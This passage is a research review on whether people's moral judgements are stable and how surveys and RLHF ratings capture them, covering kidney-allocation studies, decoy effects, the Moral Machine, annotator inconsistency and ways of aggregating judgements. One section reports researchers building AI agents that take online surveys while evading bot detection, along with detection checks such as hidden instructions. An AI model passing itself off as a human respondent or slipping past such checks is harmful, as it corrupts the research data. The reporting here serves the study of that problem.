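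The groups are only approximate. In the paper, a person's overall model stability is a sum over pairs of consecutive sessions, so someone who finished five sessions has four terms and someone who finished three has two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, people who left early would tend to have low model stability. They would also tend to have slightly inflated response stability, because they saw each comparison fewer times. Some of the 49 people with steady answers and unsteady models may be in that group only because they left early.

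Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers. Its error rate on held-out answers was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect model would make more errors on people who change their answers more often.

When the researchers instead trained one model, GPT-2, on answers pooled from everyone, the gap shrank to 5 points, but only because the pooled model did worse for everybody. It also made more errors on the people who were steady on both measures than on the two mixed groups, perhaps because the steady people tended to follow simple rules of their own, which a model of the average person may miss. GPT-2 is a very old language model, so a current one might do better.

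In three of four tests, models trained on one session from the least steady group also made more errors the further ahead they predicted. This could have happened because these people's priorities drifted, or because they became less careful as the study went on.

### What a change means

A person who chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may have made a mistake, become tired, worked out what they think, or changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the person may also be indifferent between the two patients, in which case their way of deciding might not have changed.

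Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of reasoned change by asking their participants about the same dilemmas a third time, and got usable answers from 241 people. If people had changed their minds for a reason, most should have kept the new judgement, but those who had crossed the midpoint were more likely than others to cross it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. The researchers conclude that most changes were not reasoned.

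However, their figures suggest that some of the changes lasted at least another week. If each week's answer were an independent draw from the same unchanging tendencies, about half of the people whose first two answers differed would switch back in the third week. A rough calculation from the published odds suggests that only about a third did, compared with about 9% who switched in the third week after giving the same answer twice. Few participants reported having reconsidered, but people can settle into a new view without noticing, so a lasting change isn't necessarily a reasoned one.

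Fatigue and learning are especially hard to tell apart. Suppose someone starts by weighing dependents, life-years and past crimes, and by the fifth session looks only at life-years. She may be tired and taking a shortcut, or she may have found, after 200 comparisons, that life-years are what she cares about. Keswani and colleagues raise both possibilities for the participants who came to rely more on one feature, and conclude that choices can't show which is right because they don't record why someone changed.

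The timing of the changes might help show whether they came from tiredness or learning. Tiredness should build up during a 22-minute session and wear off before the next one, about two days later on average, whereas learning should carry over. But boredom with the whole study could carry over too. Paying some people to take extra time over the later comparisons would help more. If they went back to weighing three features, the shortcut was probably due to fatigue.

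A different test, offering one of two patients an extra year of life, would help identify indifference. Someone who was indifferent between the patients should now choose the one offered the extra year. If they still waver, they probably either can't easily compare the considerations involved or have no view on the question.

### Which answer a system should follow

The right answer to follow depends on why the person changed.

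| Reason for the change | Answer to follow |
|---|---|
| An occasional slip | The person's most frequent answer |
| Fatigue | Answers from when the person was rested |
| Learning what they think | The later answers, once they have settled |
| A changed mind | The new answer, if the person stands by it |
| Indifference | Neither; treat the patients as tied and use a separate tie-breaking rule |

Software designers can't avoid making this choice when they pick a training method. Keswani and colleagues note that some methods give more weight to recent answers and others are built to tolerate noisy ones. Using the first kind assumes that people learn or change their minds, while using the second assumes that they make mistakes. If people take shortcuts as they tire, a method that favours recent answers would give those shortcuts the most weight.

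Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a more basic worry about people who give incompatible moral judgements of the same act at different times. The judgements can't both be correct, and if there is no independent way to tell which one is right, they argue, neither deserves much trust. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without needing a reason, but people expect a moral judgement to stay the same unless there is a reason to change it.

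This argument is strong when someone says an act is wrong one week and right the next. It is weaker when people have to choose which of two closely matched patients gets a kidney. If they think either choice would be fine, picking A on Monday and B on Thursday involves no contradiction. Because a two-button survey can't separate these cases, it would help to add a third option, "either would be acceptable".

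The choice still matters to the patients even when the person choosing is indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues argue that who gets a kidney shouldn't depend on a passing mood, and that policies on such questions shouldn't rest on surveys that ask people only once. They accept single surveys where 80 to 90% stability is good enough or where the answer is clear. As a compromise, a survey could repeat only the close comparisons, which would take fewer questions than repeating them all.

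### A third, inferior option

Some changes in people's answers have a known cause unrelated to the merits of the options. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues show that the way researchers ask a question can reverse which of two actions people judge more moral. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under different wordings and found further evidence that wording can make some moral judgements unreliable.

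Adding an option that nobody should want can also change a choice. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked 51 students to choose among disaster rescue plans. Each student saw the same two plans twice, each time with a different third plan as a decoy.

| | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40% chance of saving 25 people | 40% chance of saving 25 people |
| Plan B | 30% chance of saving 33 people | 30% chance of saving 33 people |
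| Decoy | 40% chance of saving 22 people | 25% chance of saving 33 people |

The decoy on the left is clearly worse than plan A, and the one on the right is clearly worse than plan B. Neither gives anyone a reason to change their choice between A and B. Yet some students picked whichever plan beat the decoy, A in the version on the left and B in the one on the right, a pattern called the attraction effect.

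Most students chose the same plan both times. When the decoy was worse on one attribute, as in this example, 84% of the students' switches followed the decoy, compared with the 50% expected if they had switched at random. When the decoy was worse than both plans, there were few switches, and only 33% of them followed it.

The effect also appeared, though less reliably, in some choices with fewer numbers, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, given each one's motive for robbery and chance of reoffending. In an experiment with 475 people, most switches went against the decoy when people chose laptops or boots by price and how well the maker treated its workers. After Hao and Lewis widened the price differences, over 80% of switches in these scenarios followed the decoy. The results show that the effect can occur in many kinds of moral choice, but not how often it would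 occur in choices that researchers hadn't designed to produce it. In the final experiment, with 456 people, only about 10% of pairs of answers followed the decoy, and about 5% went against it.

Hao and Lewis favour a theory in which people make these switches because they are unsure how much each option is worth and use an easy comparison as a clue. If A clearly beats another option and B doesn't, that is slight evidence for A, so Hao and Lewis don't regard the switches as irrational. In a parallel experiment with monetary gambles, people who followed the decoy more often also tended to choose gambles with higher expected winnings, which supports the theory. Hao and Lewis found no such link for rescue plans, possibly because nearly everyone was already choosing about as well as they could.

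Kidney surveys that show two patients at a time prevent decoys from influencing the answers, but they also can't measure that influence. If a committee compares three patients and including the weakest one changes its choice between the other two, a model fitted to pairs will get some of the committee's decisions wrong.

### Telling people what they value

A system that learns someone's priorities might show them a summary and ask whether it is right. That could help distinguish mistakes from real views, but the summary could also change the answers that follow. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by showing people randomly assigned assessments that supposedly came from an AI.

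In every comparison, one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependents. In the two larger studies, participants read the assessment before making 20 choices. The table shows how often, on average, they chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

| What participants were told | 322 people | 369 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| An AI found that they cared more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
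| An AI found that they cared more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Expert psychologists' test found that they cared more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Expert psychologists' test found that they cared more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The evidence that the AI assessments influenced people is weak. The shift towards life expectancy fell just short of statistical significance in one study (p = 0.056) and well short in the other (p = 0.15), and assessments about dependents had no detectable effect. Only the psychologists' assessment about life expectancy had a clear effect (p < 0.001). The studies are from 2020, and people who now use AI every day may give its assessments of them either more or less weight.

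In the smallest study, 91 people made ten choices, read an assessment, and then made the same ten choices again. Their answers hardly changed. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants may have already settled on a rule, which was easy because one of the two patients was the same every time. This is a reason to collect people's choices before showing them a summary.

People will also accept a baseless summary of their priorities. The researchers told 67 participants that they cared more about dependents, then asked whether they agreed, and 46 said yes. Their replies were still related to their later choices. Those who agreed chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 34% of the time, compared with 81% for those who disagreed. Some may have been describing priorities they already had, but because they replied before choosing, others may have chosen to match what they had just said.

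## What a moral survey question measures

People can only choose among the answers a survey offers. Someone who gives the same answer every time may still disagree with all the options, or may understand the question differently from the researcher who wrote it.

### Leaving out equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine decide which group a self-driving car should kill. A visitor who thinks cars should ignore sex and age has no option to say so. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that this missing option is why people seemed to want cars to value some lives above others.

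In one study, 2,352 American and British adults answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. One group had two options for each question, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. On that question, 87.7% of people given two options chose to save women, but 97.9% of those given three chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

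People might have liked the third option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it when the choice involved sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or social status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only facts such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered their age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes.

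These answers don't contradict the ones people gave when they had only two options. Someone who thinks sex shouldn't count still has to choose one when two groups differ only in sex. They could choose at random, but if they lean slightly towards saving women, they will probably choose the women. A model is fitted only to the choices, so it can't distinguish a slight leaning that nearly everyone follows from a strong conviction. If 87.7% of choices favour the women, the Bradley-Terry model puts the women's score ahead by ln(0.877/0.123), or about 2, which is a large difference for a feature that hardly anyone in the other group wanted cars to consider.

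The distortion is worse in surveys that produce many ties. In the kidney survey, two patients rarely match on everything a participant cares about, so a factor that only breaks ties gets a small weight. The Moral Machine deliberately includes dilemmas that contrast men with women or executives with homeless people, so tie-breakers probably decide many more of its answers.

Awad and colleagues objected in the same issue of *Nature* that the wording of the third option made it attractive, since one could just as accurately say the car will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in their second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions. Some of that drop may come from the change in sample, because the second study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online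 jobs, while the first used samples designed to resemble the two countries' populations.

Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves in all 13 dilemmas. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data. That is true, but the argument assumes that visitors treated every click as a vote on a general rule. Someone who imagines one crash at a time may save the child each time and still oppose a rule that ranks people by age.

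Their best evidence comes from the summary page that visitors could edit after making their decisions. It had nine sliders, each running between two extremes such as saving the young and saving the old, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The reply reports the settings of 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider.

| | Choices in the dilemmas | Slider settings | Chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's studies |
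|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Weak preference for women | Mostly equal | 98% (first study), 93% (second) |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | Mostly equal | 89% (second study) |
| Social status | Preference for high status | Mostly equal | 85% (second study) |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Favour the young | About 80% (first study) |

The forced choices clearly misrepresent what visitors would endorse on social status, and Awad and colleagues accept this. Whether they also misrepresent visitors' views on age is still disputed. Each slider started near the position that the visitor's own choices implied, which may have pulled the final settings towards those choices. This makes the equal settings for status more convincing, since many visitors must have moved the slider to reach them, but it weakens the evidence that people want cars to favour the young.

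Offering equal treatment as an option creates a new problem because people can understand "equal" in different ways, as Paulo and Bigman point out in a later paper. Suppose a car must hit either one person or two. Equal treatment could mean giving both groups the same chance of survival, or it could mean saving the two because every life counts the same. Even if nearly everyone supported equal treatment, an engineer still wouldn't know which rule to program.

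### Answers without a settled view

A survey that offers every reasonable option can still get answers from people who had no view before they saw the question. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish several ways an answer can fail to reflect a real preference.

A person with no view on a question may answer it only because they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers, now called non-attitudes, in 1964. He found that on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly correlated. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option sharply changed the pattern of answers.

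Other people form a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out. They may judge a treatment with a "90% survival rate" differently from one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this the construction of preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think that such answers still carry some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can treat that as a weak preference for A. This seems reasonable as long as the survey's contexts resemble those in which people will use the system.

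People can also hold settled views but read the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting. "Which patient should get the kidney?" could mean "Who would benefit most?" to one participant and "Who deserves it most?" to another. Because these two participants answered different questions, averaging their answers doesn't produce a compromise between their values, and researchers need to rewrite the question instead.

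| | Pattern that would reveal it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers vary when the identical question comes back, and don't fit the person's answers to related questions | Attention checks; a repeat so soon that the person remembers the first answer |
| View built on the spot | Answers hold steady under one wording but shift when the wording or order changes | Attention checks; exact repeats |
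| Different reading | Each person is consistent, but people who agree on related questions split on this one, often by group | Attention checks; repeats; most rewordings |

Repeated kidney comparisons are good evidence that participants weren't answering at random, because they repeated their usual answers far more often than chance would produce. They are weaker evidence that the question itself didn't shape the answers. The order of the features changed, but the features and their wording stayed the same, so if seeing "alcoholic drinks per day" on a list made people think that drinking should count, it would have done so every time.

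### Inconsistent annotators

The same questions arise about the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people will like. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

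One study counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same annotator's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. But an appendix gives 55% for a much larger set of PRISM pairs with the same similarity cut-off.

The PluriHarms figure is too high. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be worse in four of those pairs, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In a later analysis, they counted about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases as correct because the annotator had rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

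The three remaining pairs, which make the same request in different words, are a better test. For these, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher judged the prompts equivalent, and annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average than the second, so some may have seen a real difference between the two.

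PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and reply. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as views built on the spot, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. In the most extreme case, a person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference that might explain it, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that class, but none of the four about moral or political values. The PRISM results therefore show that people give arbitrary scores to greetings, but offer little evidence that people lack views on moral questions.

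### What the headline figures measure

The paper's best-known result uses another measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator a and theme t with at least five prompts, the ratio is

inconsistency = variance of a's ratings within t / average variance of a's ratings in random sets of the same size

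A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would across a random mix of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts within a theme are different prompts, and some may deserve much higher ratings than others. Here are two imaginary annotators rating five prompts about animals, which range from a question about putting down a sick pet to a request for a torture scene:

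| | Ratings | Variance | Ratio, if random sets have a variance of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 | 1,170 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 26 | 0.03 |

Anna gets a high ratio because she distinguishes between the prompts, while Ben gets a low one because he rates anything about harming animals as very harmful. These numbers don't show which of them would give the same ratings next week.

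Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgement of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The paper's details point to smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

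To count flipped judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different judgement on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. It is also unclear how many judgements would flip if the researchers removed half of the annotators at random. Some surely would, because a vote of five people can easily go either way on a prompt close to the cut-off.

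An 11% change would still matter to a developer, especially since the two halves differed in a consistent direction. Annotators with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful (the correlation was −0.65), so a chatbot trained only on their ratings would probably refuse more requests. Part of this correlation may come from the scale. If someone rates every prompt in the dangerous themes close to 100, their ratings can vary little within those themes, while their low ratings of harmless prompts keep the variance of random sets high.

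### No view, or a more complex one

A developer should give less weight to ratings from annotators with high ratios if those annotators have no real views. But if they are like Anna, removing them would be a serious mistake, because the chatbot would learn from Ben that a question about a sick pet is nearly as harmful as a request for a torture scene.

There is some reason to think that many are like Anna. *PluriHarms* deliberately covers prompts from harmless to harmful, including many that people disagree about, so careful annotators should spread their ratings out. It also found that annotators' traits, such as their education and experience of toxic content, combined with the prompts' content to explain systematic disagreement, and that models tailored to individuals predicted ratings better. Ratings from people with no views would be hard to predict in this way. But these results cover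 all the annotators together, so those with high ratios may still have been answering arbitrarily. There is a parallel in the kidney studies, where participants whose answers were less steady also tended to use more features.

Showing annotators the same prompts again after a week or two would resolve much of this uncertainty. Anna would give roughly the same five ratings, while someone without a view would give five new ones. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so nobody can run this test on its existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that future projects repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predict who will have a high ratio, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by choosing different annotators.

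### Careless answers

Some inconsistent answers come from people who aren't trying. In a 2022 paper, the psychologists Margaret Webb and June Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses to their online survey came from humans and blamed bots for the rest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, more recent papers instead attribute most bad answers to people.

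Researchers don't have a dependable way to remove these answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three methods on a survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up for online polls: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching people to a list of registered voters. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method did so reliably. Matching people to the voter list increased error because it also removed real respondents.

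Participants who click at random pull the results towards 50% and shrink a model's fitted weights towards zero. If 99% of attentive people choose patient A and a tenth of all participants click at random, the figure falls to about 94%. Results that were already near 50% hardly change. People who agree with every statement, or always click the same side, distort the results more unless researchers vary the statements and shuffle the positions.

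### Answers written by AI

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could take surveys by itself. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. This shows what an agent can do, but not how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a survey platform for months. They also want researchers to distinguish such agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. (One of the five works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.)

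Three other teams have measured AI use on several platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded how 250 people typed and pasted answers to a survey about drones in mid-2025. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested 893 respondents from seven platforms and 211 people who took the survey in person.

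| | What they counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People whose written answers looked AI-assisted | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

The figures differ partly because the teams counted different things. Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm their suspicions. Some of the respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests may have been humans pasting text, and 2.4% of those who took the survey in person failed too. Gordon and colleagues' low figures deserve some caution because the lead author works for Prolific and the study used Prolific's own detector, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. In a trial, that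 detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. All three teams agree that Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in mid-2026, was far worse than the alternatives. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often survey workers use AI, by matching workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers made 64% of those submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be somewhat higher, because the histories don't cover other chatbots and the heaviest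 users may not have volunteered theirs.

Moral surveys are especially hard to protect from AI-generated answers because participants mostly click instead of typing. Of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues tried, the best looked for unnatural typing, such as a very even rhythm. It flagged every commercial agent that had only simple instructions and none of the people who took the survey in person. This test can't work on a survey that people answer by clicking one of two buttons. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents take the same survey 40 times each. The agents' written answers differed clearly from people's, but their ratings on numerical scales didn't. According to Guntuku, half of the AI-assisted submissions involved questions with fixed options, which the platform's AI detector doesn't cover.

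The usual attention checks don't help much either. Those in the kidney survey would catch someone clicking at random, but any current chatbot would pass them.

Cost offers some protection against AI agents that answer surveys, though less than it used to. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected, but each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. Some of Rilla and colleagues' agents ran on a single computer and cost only the electricity, but they failed other checks, such as a hidden instruction that only software would read.

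AI answers can bias a moral survey in a way that random clicks don't. Suppose 53% of people would choose patient A, and 5% of submissions come from chatbots that all choose patient B. The share choosing A falls to about 50%. If 41% of submissions came from such chatbots, the share would fall to 31%, and the result would be the opposite of what most people think. Chatbots may well agree with one another like this, since the ten language models all favoured the same person in comparisons that divided human participants.

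Zhang and colleagues asked survey respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. Once they removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some of the respondents they removed may have been humans who use AI and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

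Researchers could ask participants to type a reason for a few of their choices, which would make fake choices easier to detect. A suspicious explanation wouldn't prove that the choice was fake, because some people would choose for themselves and let a chatbot write the reason. Honest explanations would also show whether two people who picked the same patient had understood the question the same way.

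## Combining many people's judgements into one answer

Even careful, honest people disagree about which patient should get a kidney, and a hospital can give it to only one. There are at least four ways to combine their judgements, and the method can determine who gets the kidney.

Suppose patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 life-years, and patient B has no dependents and would gain 20. Three committee members have these fitted weights (the numbers are invented):

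| | Weight per dependent | Weight per life-year | A's score minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1.0 | 0.08 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Tom | 0.8 | 0.04 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Elena | 0.3 | 0.36 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Average of the weights | 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 45% |

A majority label takes one choice from each member and keeps the more common one. Because Priya and Tom sometimes waver, the label here is A about 61% of the time and B about 39%. A model trained on the label can't learn that the members disagreed, or that the result might have been different on another day.

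Averaging the weights favours B, even though two of the three members lean towards A, because Elena's larger score difference outweighs the other two. That difference may not mean that she cares more, since people who answer more consistently also get larger fitted weights.

In a vote among the fitted models, each model's vote goes to the patient it scores higher, and A wins two to one. Voting removes the wavering, but it also discards how far apart the scores are.

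The last option is to keep the whole distribution, which shows that two members lean towards A and one is nearly certain of B. This discards the least information, but someone still has to pick a rule for choosing a patient. They can at least see whose view the rule overrides.

### Small panels and real disagreement

Suppose 70% of people would call an act wrong, and a researcher asks five people at random. The majority label will be "not wrong" if no more than two of the five call the act wrong. The probability of that is

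0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16

So about one label in six will be the opposite of what most people think. The risk depends on the size of the panel and on how evenly people divide:

| Share of people who call the act wrong | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |

This is sampling error, and a large enough panel will nearly eliminate it, but the disagreement will remain. If the researcher asks a million people, about 300,000 will say the act isn't wrong, and the label will still hide their view.

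Panel size affects how accurate a model appears when it is scored against the panel's majority answer. If 70% of people share the same view of each act, a model that always predicts that view will match 70% of individual answers, 84% of majority answers from panels of five, and nearly all majority answers from very large panels. A high score against majority answers therefore doesn't show that the model would predict what individuals think.

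If each person answers only once and 70% call the act wrong, we also can't tell whether 70% of people firmly believe it is wrong or everyone wavers and calls it wrong 70% of the time.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system to choose for a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash, in cases that the law doesn't settle. It has four steps:

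1. Collect pairwise comparisons. They used 18.3 million answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each visitor's answers. The model gives a weight to each of 23 features, such as the number of children in a group and whether the group is crossing legally.
3. Average the weights across all visitors.
4. When the car faces a new dilemma, use the averaged model to work out how voters would rank the possible outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

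The individual models are close relatives of the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a visitor chooses outcome x over outcome z is

P(choose x) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the visitor's list of weights and Φ is an S-shaped curve based on the bell curve, used in place of the logistic function.

The choice of voting rule in the fourth step would normally matter, because different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Plurality counts only first places, while the Borda count gives points for every position. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their system, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking.

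The proof works because the averaged model adds the same amount of random noise to every score. If a ranking puts a higher-scoring outcome above a lower-scoring one, swapping the two can't produce a more common ranking. The car therefore only has to compute the scores and pick the outcome with the highest one.

This is convenient, but the "voters" in the final step are noisy copies of one average person, because the third step has already averaged away the real disagreements. Under the Borda count, removing losing options can reverse a real electorate's choice between two others, which can't happen in the averaged model. In an example from the paper, half of the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count picks x, with 6 points to 5 for y. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2.

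To see how much averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count of rankings drawn from the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when a dilemma had two outcomes and 95.1% when it had ten. So for these visitors, averaging seldom changes the result. But both methods start from the same fitted models, and nobody knows how all 1.3 million visitors would have voted on a new dilemma, so the figures don't show that the system chooses what they would choose.

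The individual models are the weaker part. With 23 features and about 14 answers per visitor, some set of weights will usually fit every answer perfectly, and the best-fitting weights are then infinite. Noothigattu and colleagues don't describe any limit on the weights. Without one, the point at which their software stopped searching would affect how much each visitor counted in the average.

In their simulations with 20 voters, 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the same winner as the voters' true weights only 74.6% of the time. In an easier version with 10 features, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.3% when they doubled the number of voters, so much of the error probably cancels out among 1.3 million people. They accept that 14 answers may be too few to model each person accurately, and suggest Kim and colleagues' method as a remedy.

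### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral priorities, drawn from survey answers, only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the standard algorithm picks one of them arbitrarily.

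A survey first asked 100 online workers which features of patients should and should not count. Age was the most popular, with 80 people saying it should count and 10 saying it should not, although the survey had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came second, and general health came third.

Another 289 workers compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each patient. They set the score of the most popular patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, a 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer scored 0.10, and a 70-year-old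 heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second considers only sets of swaps that reach this number and picks the set whose patients have the highest total score. Two patients with low scores therefore always take precedence over one with a high score.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and adapted algorithms both found a match for about 62% of patients. Under the standard algorithm, each type of patient had about the same chance of a match. Under the adapted one, the most popular type was matched nearly twice as often as the least popular, which is a large effect for a rule that only breaks ties. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

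Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the use of these scores as measures of benefit to society. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point themselves. To test whether the size of the scores matters, they kept the order of the eight types but replaced the scores with numbers falling in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

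That answers the objection when the scores only break ties, because they are never used to decide whether one patient should outweigh two. If they were, the original scores would imply that one healthy 30-year-old outweighs four 30-year-olds with skin cancer in remission, a comparison no participant was asked to make.

Disagreement about the order matters because the results depend mostly on it. The scores imply that about 70% of workers would choose the 30-year-old with cancer in remission over the 30-year-old heavy drinker. A tie-breaker that follows the order favours the patient in remission every time the two are otherwise tied. A lottery with 70–30 odds would better reflect the division of opinion, but it would leave some patients' treatment to chance.

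### ETHICS and Delphi

Around 2021, researchers began to train language models on moral judgements of written situations. One early dataset was ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a partly crowdsourced collection of "clear cut" scenarios, labelled according to five schools of ethical thought. Using only clear cases makes majority labels much more reliable, because a panel of five will rarely get the majority view wrong when 90% of people agree. But a model's score on clear cases is weak evidence of how it would handle cases that divide people.

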